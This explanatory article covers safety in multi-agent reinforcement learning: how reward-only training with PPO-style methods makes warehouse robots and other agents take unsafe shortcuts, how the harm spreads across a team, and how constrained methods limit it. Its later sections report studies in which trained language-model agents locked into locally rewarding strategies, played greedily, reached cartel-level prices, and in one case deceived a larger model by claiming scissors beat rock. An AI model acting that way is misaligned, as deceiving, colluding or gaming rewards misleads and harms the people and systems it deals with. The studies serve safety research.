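# Unsafe behaviour in multi-agent policy optimization: how it arises, how it affects the whole system, and how it is prevented

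## Multi-agent policy optimization and what counts as unsafe

Multi-agent policy optimization is a family of methods for training several decision-makers, or agents, together. Each agent follows a rule for choosing actions. The training program runs the agents in a shared, usually simulated environment, records the reward they collect, and changes each rule slightly in the direction that earned more. It repeats this process, often over millions of steps. These methods belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the wider study of agents that learn together by trial and error. Researchers test them mostly on video games and simulated robots, and the intended uses include warehouses, road traffic and drone swarms.

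Consider two robots that carry loads through a shared warehouse. One aisle, the shortest way to the loading dock, is too narrow for both.

### Agents, policies and reward

Each robot is an agent. The state is the full situation in the warehouse at one moment, including where both robots are, how fast they are moving and what they are carrying. Each robot receives only partial information about the state, called its observation, which might be a laser scan of the next few metres and its own delivery order. At every time step, both robots simultaneously choose an action (drive on, turn or wait). The two choices together form the joint action, which determines how likely each possible next state is. An episode is one run, from the starting positions until the loads arrive or time runs out.

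A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, normally one that gives each action a probability. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it over the agent's whole history of observations and actions, since a robot that saw its partner enter the aisle three seconds ago had better remember it. Many papers simplify and let the policy depend on the latest observation, or even on the full state. The joint policy π is all the agents' policies taken together, and its probabilities multiply:

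π(a¹, a² | s) = π¹(a¹ | s) · π²(a² | s)

The robots choose their actions independently, so if each enters the aisle with probability 0.5, both enter at once a quarter of the time. They can take turns only by basing their actions on what they observe.

The reward is a number that the environment returns after every joint action, for instance 10 for a delivery and −0.1 for each step that passes. Training aims at the expected discounted reward

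J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the chance in the policies and the environment. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

### The policy gradient and the size of a step

The policy is usually a neural network, and policy optimization works directly on its parameters θ. The agents act for a while. The training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than usual and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction as

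ĝ = average over recorded steps of [ ∇θ log πθ(a | s) · Â ]

The term ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the change in parameters that makes the recorded action a more probable in state s. This change is scaled by an estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the expected discounted reward after action a in state s if the policy chooses every later action, and V is the expected discounted reward if the policy chooses the first action too. Suppose V is 6 at the mouth of the aisle, and Q is 8 if the robot first waits for its partner to come out. Waiting then has an advantage of 2, so the update makes it more frequent. V is not known in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it.

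How far to move along ĝ is the harder matter. The recorded steps come from the old policy. Once the policy has changed a lot, the robots spend their time in places that the records barely cover, and the old advantages are a poor guide there. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on the damage. Write L(π′) for the reward that the old records predict for a new policy π′. Then

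J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · KL_max(π, π′)

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the sum, over all actions, of the old probability times the logarithm of old over new. Shifting a fifty-fifty choice to sixty-forty gives about 0.02. KL_max is the largest such value over all states. Maximizing the right-hand side at every update can never lower the true J. However, the penalty coefficient C is the largest advantage multiplied by 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 at γ = 0.99, so the permitted steps are minute. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore drops the penalty and caps the average KL divergence of each update at a fixed δ. The policies within the cap form the trust region. This allows useful steps, but the proof of steady improvement no longer applies. For the capped version, Schulman and colleagues could report only that reward tended to keep rising.

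Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the 2017 method, gets a similar effect with less computation. Let ρ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

with ε at, say, 0.2. Take a robot that waited with probability 0.5 and did well out of it. The objective rises until the probability of waiting reaches 0.6 and then goes flat, so a further increase earns nothing in this update. If waiting turned out badly, the gain stops at 0.4. The min keeps the clip from hiding a loss: when a probability has moved the wrong way, the objective counts the full damage.

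Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result. The same objective with no limit on the step scored −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. Clipping is looser than a trust region because it removes the incentive for the policy to move further but sets no hard bound on how far it moves.

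### Training together, acting alone

The simplest way to train two robots is to give each its own PPO learner and ignore that the other is learning too. This is called independent PPO, or IPPO. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on battles in a strategy video game. Each agent estimates V from its own observations and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The standard theoretical guarantees of convergence fail because the partner's policy changes with every update. For example, an aisle that was usually empty early in training may usually be occupied later. Papers use the name IPPO slightly differently. The 2020 agents shared one set of network weights, while *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) gives each agent its own policy and value function.

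*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), a version of PPO in which the critic takes in global information, such as the positions of both robots, while each policy still works from a local observation. The critic can use global information because it is needed only during training, to make the advantage estimates less noisy, and not once the robots are on the warehouse floor.

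This arrangement is centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative MARL. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally, and uses the term for any training that involves information or coordination the agents lack during execution. One alternative is a single central policy that chooses the joint action, but this needs constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten robots have nearly ten million. The other alternative is for the agents to learn separately from start to finish, which requires no central training phase but gives up any information they could have gained from one.

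It is unclear how much the shared critic helps. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO won 80% of games on one hard StarCraft map and 60% on another, compared with 0% and 9% for MAPPO, using MAPPO figures from concurrent work. Yu and colleagues, with their own implementation, then got 100% and 88% for MAPPO on the same two maps and 98% and 84% for IPPO. Most of the earlier gap seems to have come from implementation. The methods did differ in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. With two players, both scored about 24 points out of 25, but with five, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8. This is consistent with the critic's extra information helping more when more players hold hidden cards, but the evidence comes from only one game.

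### Updating one agent after another

IPPO and MAPPO update all agents at once. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a small game in which this makes the agents do worse. Two agents each choose a number, and the reward is the product of the two. The numbers could represent how far two robots meeting head-on each swerve to their own right, with negative numbers for left. The robots pass each other if the signs agree and collide if the signs differ. Each robot's policy is a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at −0.25 for robot 1 and 0.25 for robot 2, so the expected reward is about −0.06.

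Each robot's best change is towards the side its partner leans to, which is right for robot 1 and left for robot 2. With a trust region of δ = 0.5, each centre can move by 1, and either move alone would raise the expected reward to 0.19. If both robots move at once, they swap sides and collide harder, with centres at 0.75 and −0.75 and an expected reward of −0.56. If robot 1 instead moves first, to 0.75, and robot 2 responds to that new position, robot 2 moves right to 1.25 and the expected reward is 0.94.

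HATRPO and HAPPO (the first two letters stand for "heterogeneous-agent") work this second way. Each round draws a random order; the first agent updates, the next computes its update with the first one's change factored in, and so on down the line. The justification is an identity that holds in any cooperative game with a shared reward. For two robots it reads

A(s, a¹, a²) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²)

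The joint advantage is the sum of the individual advantages if each agent's term takes the earlier agents' actions as given. If every term is positive, so is the total. Kuba and colleagues proved that, for an idealized version of the algorithm, J never decreases from one round to the next and the joint policies approach Nash equilibria, meaning joint policies that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can be much worse than the best joint policy. For example, if a load takes two robots to lift, it may stay on the floor forever because neither robot gains by trying alone.

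In practice, HATRPO keeps TRPO's cap on KL divergence and HAPPO uses PPO's clipping, so both only approximate the algorithm that the proof covers. On simulated robots in which each limb or joint is a separate agent, both beat IPPO and MAPPO, and HATRPO beat HAPPO on almost every task. On three StarCraft maps, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all won 100% of games, so we can learn little about any of them from those results.

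Part of the advantage may come from separate networks. IPPO and MAPPO commonly use one network for all agents, which can limit the reward they reach. Suppose the reward is 1 when exactly one robot enters the aisle, and both robots observe the same thing. If they share a policy, the best they can do is each enter with probability one half, which succeeds half the time. Separate policies can succeed every time by having one robot enter and the other wait. In the n-agent game that Kuba and colleagues analyse, the best shared policy earns only 2/2ⁿ of the optimal reward, or 0.2% with ten agents.

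When agents update in sequence, each agent's update is weighted by the product of the probability changes of all the agents before it. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) points out that this product quickly becomes noisy for agents late in the order. With only two robots, the noise would be slight.

### Costs, limits and the constrained Markov game

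All four algorithms maximize only reward. A designer who wants the robots to stop colliding could subtract reward for each collision, but would then have to guess how many deliveries one collision is worth. Alternatively, the designer can define a cost separate from the reward, for example 1 for every step in which the robots touch and 0 otherwise. J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of this cost, just as J(π) is the expected discounted sum of reward. The designer then sets a cost limit d.

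For a single agent, this gives the constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states it with any number of costs, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if it keeps every J_C(π) at or below its limit, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest J(π). A feasible policy is not guaranteed to exist, so its existence must be checked or assumed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) assumes it.

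Because the limit d applies to the average cost, the best policy that satisfies it may be one that chooses at random between a safe action and an unsafe one. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 10 with an expected cost of 1, a detour earns 6 with no cost, and d is 0.25. A robot that must always take the same route has to take the detour. A robot that takes the shortcut at random a quarter of the time earns 7 on average, and its expected cost is exactly at the limit. Other forms of safety requirement rule out this kind of policy.

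Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extend the model to several agents as the constrained Markov game. In the notation above, the problem is:

maximize J(π) over joint policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d for each cost C and its limit d

With one agent, this reduces to the constrained Markov decision process. With more, the next state depends on the joint action, each agent can have its own costs and limits, and whether the limits are met depends on the joint policy. For example, a robot that drives into the aisle without looking may never collide with anything if its partner always waits, but it exceeds its collision limit within minutes when paired with a copy of itself.

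Papers differ on whether each agent has its own costs or the whole team shares one. In Gu and colleagues' version, each cost depends on the state and on one agent's own action, so the other agents affect it only through the states they bring about. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses one cost for the whole team, which depends on the joint action and has a single limit. Its example is three warehouse robots carrying one rigid payload together. If the payload hits an obstacle, it is hard to tell which robot caused the collision.

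Both papers treat the fully cooperative case, as does most work on safe MARL. Every agent receives the same reward, so the two robots never compete for a delivery. When agents have separate rewards, as the robots of two rival firms in one warehouse would, no single J(π) ranks their joint policies. Researchers then usually look for an equilibrium that stays within the limits, rather than a best joint policy.

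### Which actions are unsafe

An unsafe action is one that incurs a cost immediately or makes a later cost likely, for the agent itself or for others. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. It may put nobody at risk at that moment, but the traffic it disturbs can cause a hazard soon afterwards. Likewise, a robot that enters the aisle while its partner is inside touches nothing on that step, but its entry can lead to a collision later.

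The cost versions of Q, V and the advantage, which Achiam and colleagues define in the same way as for reward, measure this. If the expected future cost at the mouth of the aisle is 0.05 under the current policy and 0.40 after driving in, then driving in has a cost advantage of 0.35, which is undesirable because it means a higher expected cost.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several other definitions of safety, including one in which people label states as unsafe and the agent must never reach them, and one in which the agent must always be able to return to any state it has visited. Judging a behaviour by one of these definitions can give a different result from judging it by a cost. For example, a robot that gets permanently stuck in a dead end without touching its partner is unsafe under the second definition because it can't return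 to earlier states, but it incurs no cost if the only cost is for collisions between the robots.

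## Why training for reward leads agents to unsafe actions

Reward-only methods such as IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO raise the probability of any action with a positive reward advantage. If the reward doesn't penalize a harm, these methods reinforce a harmful shortcut just as they would a harmless one with the same advantage. Agents can therefore learn harmful actions without any motive to cause harm, even when the algorithm works correctly.

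### One update in numbers

Suppose the first robot reaches the mouth of the aisle while its partner is inside, heading for the dock. If it follows immediately, it delivers its load after 20 steps. If it waits until the aisle is clear, it delivers after 30. With a reward of 10 for the delivery, −0.1 for each step before it and γ = 0.99, the discounted return for delivering after n steps is 20 · 0.99ⁿ − 10. Q is therefore 6.36 for following and 4.79 for waiting.

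A robot that follows runs into its partner one time in four and damages the load. The damage delays neither robot, so it doesn't change the reward. A cost function would give 0.25 expected collisions for following and none for waiting, but a reward-only method has no cost function.

The robot currently follows with probability 0.2, which makes V about 5.1. Following has an advantage of about 1.25 and waiting one of about −0.31. To keep the update simple, let the policy have a single parameter θ that sets the probability of following to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At present θ is −1.39. The term ∇θ log πθ is then 0.8 for following and −0.2 for waiting, and the policy gradient is

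ĝ = 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × (−0.31) = 0.25

With a step size of 1, θ rises to −1.14 and the probability of following rises to 0.24. After ten such updates, the probability is 0.86 and expected collisions per visit to the aisle have risen from 0.05 to 0.21, while the reward has improved at every update.

Trust regions and clipping don't prevent this, because they limit the size of each policy update but don't change its direction. With ε = 0.2, PPO's objective would stop increasing once the action's probability reached 0.24, but the next update would start from 0.24 and could raise it further.

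Zheng and colleagues tested MAPPO on a similar task, in which three agents push a shared package past an obstacle. MAPPO got the package to its goal in 75.7% of test episodes, averaged over six training runs. It kept the package off the obstacle in 10.4% of episodes and did both in 8.8%, so almost nine in ten successful deliveries involved contact. Contact was avoidable, since the researchers' own method, which counts contact as a cost, delivered the package without contact in 35.6% of episodes from the same starting positions. However, that method reached the goal less often overall (42.2%).

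### What several agents add

A single robot could also learn to take a dangerous shortcut, but training several agents together makes such behaviour more likely and harder to correct.

All the agents explore at once. If each of ten robots tries something unusual on 10% of steps, at least one does so on 65% of steps, and two or more do so on 26%, which matters because some accidents happen only when two robots do something unusual together. Exploration also has to find a safe alternative before training can reinforce it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models that are already competent at the start lock into locally rewarding strategies before they discover the safe policy. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) found a similar problem in language models that set prices. A price war would have profitably deterred a rival that kept undercutting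 them, but no model learned to wage one because the models rarely tried it. The problem is probably worse in a team, since the safe alternative may require two agents to change together. A robot that tries giving way gains nothing if its partner happens to give way at the same moment.

An agent's teammates also keep changing their behaviour during training. If the two robots start at opposite ends of the aisle and each enters with probability 0.2, they meet inside 4% of the time. If training raises both probabilities to 0.86, they meet 74% of the time, about eighteen times as often, although each robot enters only about four times as often. Even a reward that counted collisions would give a poor warning at first, because the early records contain so few of them.

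Another problem arises when robots share a reward, because a collision that lowers it counts equally against the whole team, including any robot that acted correctly. These errors average out over enough episodes, but larger teams need more episodes. Zheng and colleagues illustrate what can happen before then with three robots moving a load. One should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward, but equal blame gives conflicting corrections and the load stops moving. The opposite error occurs when a dangerous shortcut succeeds and the update also reinforces whatever the other robots were doing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a related failure in teams of language models, where one member contributes almost nothing and still receives equal credit.

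Finally, an agent's observation usually doesn't include what the other agents intend to do. A laser scan can show a robot that its partner has stopped at the far end of the aisle, but not whether the partner is about to drive in. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other, when either could have crossed safely alone.

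In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) suspect that many safety failures in cooperative teams come from mismatches in timing, intent and awareness. Their experiments support this only in part. Agents posted their position and intention on a shared message board whenever they predicted danger. On two movement tasks, removing the board lowered the reward but left the cost within its limit. On one of those tasks, removing the training signal for predicting danger raised the cost from 11.3 to 28.2, above the limit of 25.

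### Safe alone and safe together

*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the MAFOCOPS algorithm, illustrates the problem with a map for each agent. Each point is a policy, and the shading shows its reward. A green rectangle encloses the policies that satisfy the agent's own safety constraints. A smaller blue rectangle marks the joint safe area, where the agents also satisfy one another's constraints. Dashed arrows, marked with crosses as unsuitable, show the updates the agents would make if each considered only its own objectives. Solid arrows show the updates that lead into the safe area.

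Suppose each robot's policy consists only of a driving speed. Either robot can brake for a wall from up to 2 metres per second, but when they approach each other in the aisle, their combined speed must not exceed 2 metres per second. If both drive at 1.5, each is within its own limit, but their combined speed of 3 is unsafe. Because faster deliveries earn more reward, reward-only updates push both speeds up, first past the joint limit and eventually past the individual ones.

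The rectangles are a simplification, because the joint safe area on one robot's map moves while the other robot learns. For example, a speed of 1.5 is safe if the partner drives at 0.5 but unsafe if it drives at 1. An update aimed at the area's old position can therefore land outside the current one.

### Subtracting a fixed penalty

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision, without changing the algorithm, prevents unsafe actions only if the penalty is large enough. In the aisle, following at once gains 1.56 more reward than waiting and causes 0.25 expected collisions, so it remains the better choice at any penalty below 1.56 / 0.25, or about 6.3. A penalty of 2, for example, lowers the reward without changing which action is better.

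A large collision penalty also causes trouble early in training, when the robots can barely drive. Suppose an untrained robot that attempts a delivery earns −4 on average before collision penalties, because it seldom arrives, and causes an average of 0.5 collisions. A robot that never moves loses 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −10. If the penalty per collision is above 12, standing still earns more than attempting the delivery. The policy updates then make the robots stop, so they no longer collect the experience they need to learn to drive safely.

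| Penalty per collision | Follow at once | Wait, then drive | Untrained attempt | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.36 | 4.79 | −4 | −10 |
| 2 | 5.86 | 4.79 | −5 | −10 |
| 8 | 4.36 | 4.79 | −8 | −10 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 4.79 | −14 | −10 |

A penalty of 8 works here, but a designer would have to know these values before training starts. There may also be no fixed penalty that works. If an untrained attempt caused one collision instead of half a collision, standing still would earn more than trying at any penalty above 6, but waiting at the aisle would still earn more than not waiting only at penalties above 6.3. A penalty that started below 6 and later rose above 6.3 could work at both stages, which is one argument for methods that adjust the penalty during training.

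A fixed penalty is also not inherently tied to the cost limit. According to *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, a baseline that subtracts costs from the reward settles on a compromise between the two and is not guaranteed to meet the limit.

A penalty weight that suits one task may not suit another. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained language models to play five strategic games against scripted opponents, with penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming outsiders. They put the payoffs of all the games on a common scale, which should have made the weights transferable, but they still used different weights for different games. The weight on exploitability ranged from 1.2 in auctions to 3.0 in negotiations.

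Arumugam and colleagues also tried a penalty that had no effect. They trained the agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. GRPO runs a group of episodes and compares each one's reward with the group average, so a penalty can change what the agents learn only if it differs between those episodes. Suppose two episodes earn 6 and 4, and both carry a penalty of 3. The rewards become 3 and 1, but the differences from the average are still +1 and −1, so the update is the same as without the penalty. In a preliminary experiment with this kind of uniform penalty, exploitability did not improve over 100 training steps.

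### Reward-only training on simulated robots

In 2021 Gu and colleagues knew of no public benchmark for safe MARL, so they added unsafe areas to two existing sets of robot simulations. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of one robot, and together the agents must move the robot without crashing into the unsafe areas. In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, the agents control robot arms that must fit a peg into a hole.

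The comparison covered five algorithms, with five random seeds (independent training runs) for each. IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which ignore costs, largely violated the cost limits. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which take costs into account, brought them close to zero, even when they started from unsafe policies. No algorithm got a higher reward than HAPPO on any task. But ignoring costs did not always lead to more reward, since MAPPO-Lagrangian got more than plain MAPPO on the difficult tasks with the "ant", a four-legged robot.

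Patel and Truong reran four of these algorithms in 2026 on a newer benchmark, with three seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table gives the final reward, then the final cost, for three of the algorithms. The half-cheetah is a two-legged running robot.

| Task | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 2 agents | 3068 / 667 | 2878 / 532 | 1882 / 1 |
| Half-cheetah, 6 agents | 3381 / 806 | 3249 / 740 | 1754 / 2 |
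| Ant, 2 agents | 1386 / 286 | 2041 / 428 | 1038 / 1 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1486 / 342 | 1966 / 445 | 1253 / 1 |
| Navigation, level 0 | 2.4 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 6.1 / 0 |
| Navigation, level 1 | 1.7 / 78 | 8.8 / 47 | 1.9 / 56 |
| Navigation, level 2 | 1.6 / 83 | 3.7 / 87 | 1.2 / 76 |

On the first four tasks, which involve moving at speed, the violations are as clear as in 2021. The average final cost was 525 for MAPPO and 536 for HAPPO, more than twenty times the limit. This time both earned more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian on all four tasks, including those with the ant. HAPPO no longer led on every task, as MAPPO averaged more reward on the half-cheetah, though by less than the spread between training runs.

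In the navigation tasks, no method incurred any cost at level 0, and HAPPO earned the most reward. Reward-only training can thus be harmless when the behaviour that earns the most reward happens to be safe. At level 1, no method met the cost limit. HAPPO had both the highest reward and the lowest cost of all the methods tested, including those built to reduce cost, so ignoring the cost can't be the main reason for the violations there. The task may have been too hard for the amount of training.

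### Language models trained together

The same mechanism appears when researchers train language models against each other. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a multi-agent version of GRPO to train models on three two-player games. In each game, a player benefits individually from being greedy, but both players are worse off if both are greedy. Models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, ended up playing greedily in all three games.

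In one game, two players divide ten coins each round, and each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. They do best jointly when the player with the winning hand gets every coin, which yields 100 and 0, an average of 50 per player. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands, but then both asked for all ten coins. They got five each, worth 50 and 5, an average of 27.5.

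When Piche and colleagues rewarded each player with the sum of both players' points, the average score rose to 49.9. The algorithm was otherwise the same, so the greedy behaviour came from a reward that left out the other player's loss. However, when a model trained on the summed reward played against a greedy one, it averaged only 17.5 points, while the greedy model averaged 50.6.

Training also produced some deception. A small model trained against a fixed larger one, GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, began to exploit it after about 50 steps. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock to justify taking more coins, and the larger model accepted this.

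These players had separate rewards, so they resemble the robots of two rival firms more than a team with a common task, and the harm was only a loss of points. The experiments are good evidence that joint training can reinforce behaviour that hurts others, but they don't show how often a cooperative team of language models would learn something dangerous.

Joint training can also make language models less harmful to others. Tran and Yu had small models set prices for two competing firms, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the prices set by a model with 0.6 billion parameters fell from 13.1 to 0.06 during training. The original prices were so high that they hurt the model's own profits as well as customers, so training for profit lowered them.

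In a trading game, the same model learned to order exactly the amount that its prompt gave as the asset's value. In one market setting, this habit earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would make. To test whether the traders were enforcing a cartel, Tran and Yu copied the running market and forced one trader in the copy to deviate from this habit. The other trader did not react. The traders had reached cartel profits without any threat of punishment, because training had reinforced a profitable habit.

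## How one agent's unsafe action affects the rest of the system

An unsafe action often harms agents other than the one that took it. It may cause harm only in combination with what other agents do, or it may change the state of the environment in a way that harms them later. Teammates may also prevent the harm but lose reward by working around the unsafe action. During training, one agent's behaviour changes the experience from which all the others learn.

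### Actions that are dangerous only in combination

In the earlier example, two cars cross an unprotected junction unaware of each other. Suppose they collide whenever both enter. If each enters with probability 0.5, they collide in 25% of cases. If the first car starts to enter every time, collisions rise to 50%, so the second car's risk doubles although its own policy is the same. If both cars always enter, they always collide, so the two changes together add 75 percentage points, although either alone adds only 25.

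Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess non-separable safety coupling. For two agents it is

coupling = Δ_joint − (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

Δ_joint is the change in expected future cost when both agents switch from their normal actions to other ones. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes when only the first or only the second agent switches. With more agents, the formula subtracts one such term for each agent that switches. In every case, the actions of the agents that don't switch stay fixed.

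At the junction, suppose waiting is the normal action and a collision has a cost of 1. If one car enters alone, the cost stays at 0, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0. If both enter, the cost is 1, so the coupling is 1 and accounts for all of the harm. Disturbing one car at a time in a test would not reveal it. The coupling can also be negative. Suppose two robots carry a load that falls if either lets go, and dropping it has a cost of 1. Each fault alone raises the cost by 1, but both together also raise it by only 1, so the coupling is −1.

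Larger teams create many more chances for such combinations. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each pair has an independent 0.1% risk of colliding at each step, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.999⁴⁵, or about 4.4% per step. Over 100 steps, that chance rises to about 99%, compared with about 10% for a team of two.

One agent belongs to nine of the 45 pairs. If a fault raises the risk in those nine pairs to 1%, the system's risk per step rises from 4.4% to 11.9%. The risk to each of the other nine agents roughly doubles, from 0.9% to 1.8%. Real risks are not independent, since robots at opposite ends of a warehouse can't collide and one sudden stop can endanger several neighbours at once. The calculation therefore shows how fast opportunities for harm multiply but doesn't predict an accident rate.

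### Harm that arrives later

Suppose the car that runs a red light gets through untouched but makes two others brake hard, each of which then has a 5% chance of being hit from behind three steps later. The first car's own cost is 0, but it has added 0.10 expected collisions for the others. If each agent has its own cost, the collisions count only toward the costs of cars that did nothing unusual. Gu and colleagues derive a bound on the change in one agent's expected cost that reflects this dependence on other agents' behaviour by including a term for every agent's policy change.

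The damage also depends on where the fault happens. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a learning component to training that selects which agent malfunctions and when. The component is trained to lower the team's reward as much as possible, but it is penalized for each malfunction, which favours triggering them only when they do the most harm. In a simulated road network, it concentrated malfunctions at intersections and at entry and exit points, presumably because one car's behaviour there restricts what many others can do next.

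When harm is delayed, its source can be hard to find. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made one agent in a team act badly and monitored how sensitive each agent's policy was to small changes in its observations. They flagged an agent once this sensitivity went well beyond its normal range. The first agent flagged was the true source in 84.0% to 99.1% of episodes, depending on the task and the training algorithm.

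Some of the errors arose because a teammate crossed the threshold before the faulty agent did. In one five-agent episode, the researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but agent 1 triggered the first alarm, at step 7, while agent 3's own signal stayed comparatively low. A second stage of analysis used the critic to estimate which teammates' actions had most affected agent 1, and traced the problem back to agent 3. Across the experiments, this stage corrected between 40.1% and 70.8% of the cases in which a teammate was flagged first. The method assumes that each episode has only one original fault.

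### Teammates that compensate

Other agents can sometimes prevent the harm. Suppose two robots approach each other in an aisle where their combined speed must not exceed 2 metres per second, and each normally drives at 1. If a fault makes the first robot drive at 1.2, the second can bring them back within the limit by slowing to 0.8, but its delivery then takes longer.

Zhu and colleagues call such a response cooperative resistance and argue mathematically that it should occur. Suppose the expected cost in a state is exactly at its limit, and the unaffected agents always choose the actions that earn the most reward without exceeding the limit, given what the affected agents do. If the affected agents' actions now add 0.02 to the expected cost and the total stays at the limit, the unaffected agents must have offset that 0.02 by changing their own actions.

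The argument holds only for small deviations, and only if the unaffected agents have some influence over the cost. A robot that is already stationary, for example, can't slow down any further. The argument also assumes that agents solve this problem again in every state, whereas a trained policy maps observations to actions. It will compensate only if the deviation shows up in its observations and it has learned a suitable response during training.

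Some evidence suggests that trained policies do compensate. On a simulated intersection with six cars, Zhu and colleagues predicted how the unaffected cars would change their actions at the next step. Predictions that allowed for a corrective response were closer to the actual changes than predictions that didn't, particularly when costs were high. This evidence is only indirect, because a car may change its action for many other reasons.

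An agent that compensates for another's fault can hide it. Suppose each additional metre per second is worth 3 in reward for the first robot, which has an urgent load, and 2 for the second. If the first robot speeds up from 1 to 1.2 metres per second and the second slows from 1 to 0.8, the team gains 0.6 and loses 0.4. Its reward rises by 0.2 while the combined speed stays at the limit. The first robot's fault therefore doesn't show up in either the reward or the cost, but safety depends on the second robot slowing down every time.

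*Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on real drones of whether agents can compensate when one of them fails. The researchers used MAPPO to train three drones in simulation to carry a 1.4 kg load on cables, then flew real drones with the resulting policy. When they switched off one drone in flight, it hung beneath the load as extra weight. The other two could still move the load in all three directions and control two of its three rotations. They turned the load by 180 degrees and carried it a metre sideways.

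Each of these drones observed the load and its own state, but not the other drones. Policies that also observed the other drones did worse after the failure. Their root-mean-square errors were 1.50 metres in position and 73 degrees in orientation, against 0.67 metres and 50 degrees for the policy that did not observe them. Under these policies, the system also oscillated so strongly that the hanging drone repeatedly hit the ground. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the policies' reliance on the states of all the drones, since a failed drone produces observations unlike those in training.

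Observing teammates can therefore give a fault another way to spread. On this task, policies learned about equally well with and without observations of teammates, because each drone could infer what it needed from the movement of the load. But two robots in an aisle have no shared load, so a robot that can't observe its partner can't slow down for it.

### What the other agents learn

If the fault occurs during training, the other agents adapt their policies to it. Suppose the reward now includes a collision penalty, so entering the aisle is worth 2 to a robot if its partner stays out and −6 if the partner also enters. Entering has a positive average value if the partner enters less than 25% of the time. If a fault makes the partner enter 40% of the time, entering is worth −1.2 on average, and the robot learns to stay out.

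Suppose the robot ends up entering on only 1% of its visits. Engineers then repair the partner, which goes back to entering 10% of the time. Entering is now worth 1.2 on average, but the robot collects data on it from only one visit in a hundred, so it relearns slowly. The team may keep losing deliveries long after the repair.

A fault can also obscure which actions were useful. *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of two agents that cover two landmarks, until a slow agent replaces the faster of the two. Suppose the team's return falls from 10 to 6 if the remaining agent carries on as before, but only to 8 if it moves towards the landmark that the fast agent used to cover. Relative to the usual return of 10, the advantages are −4 and −2, so training on these episodes discourages even the helpful move. As with shared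 blame for a collision, this error averages out only over many episodes.

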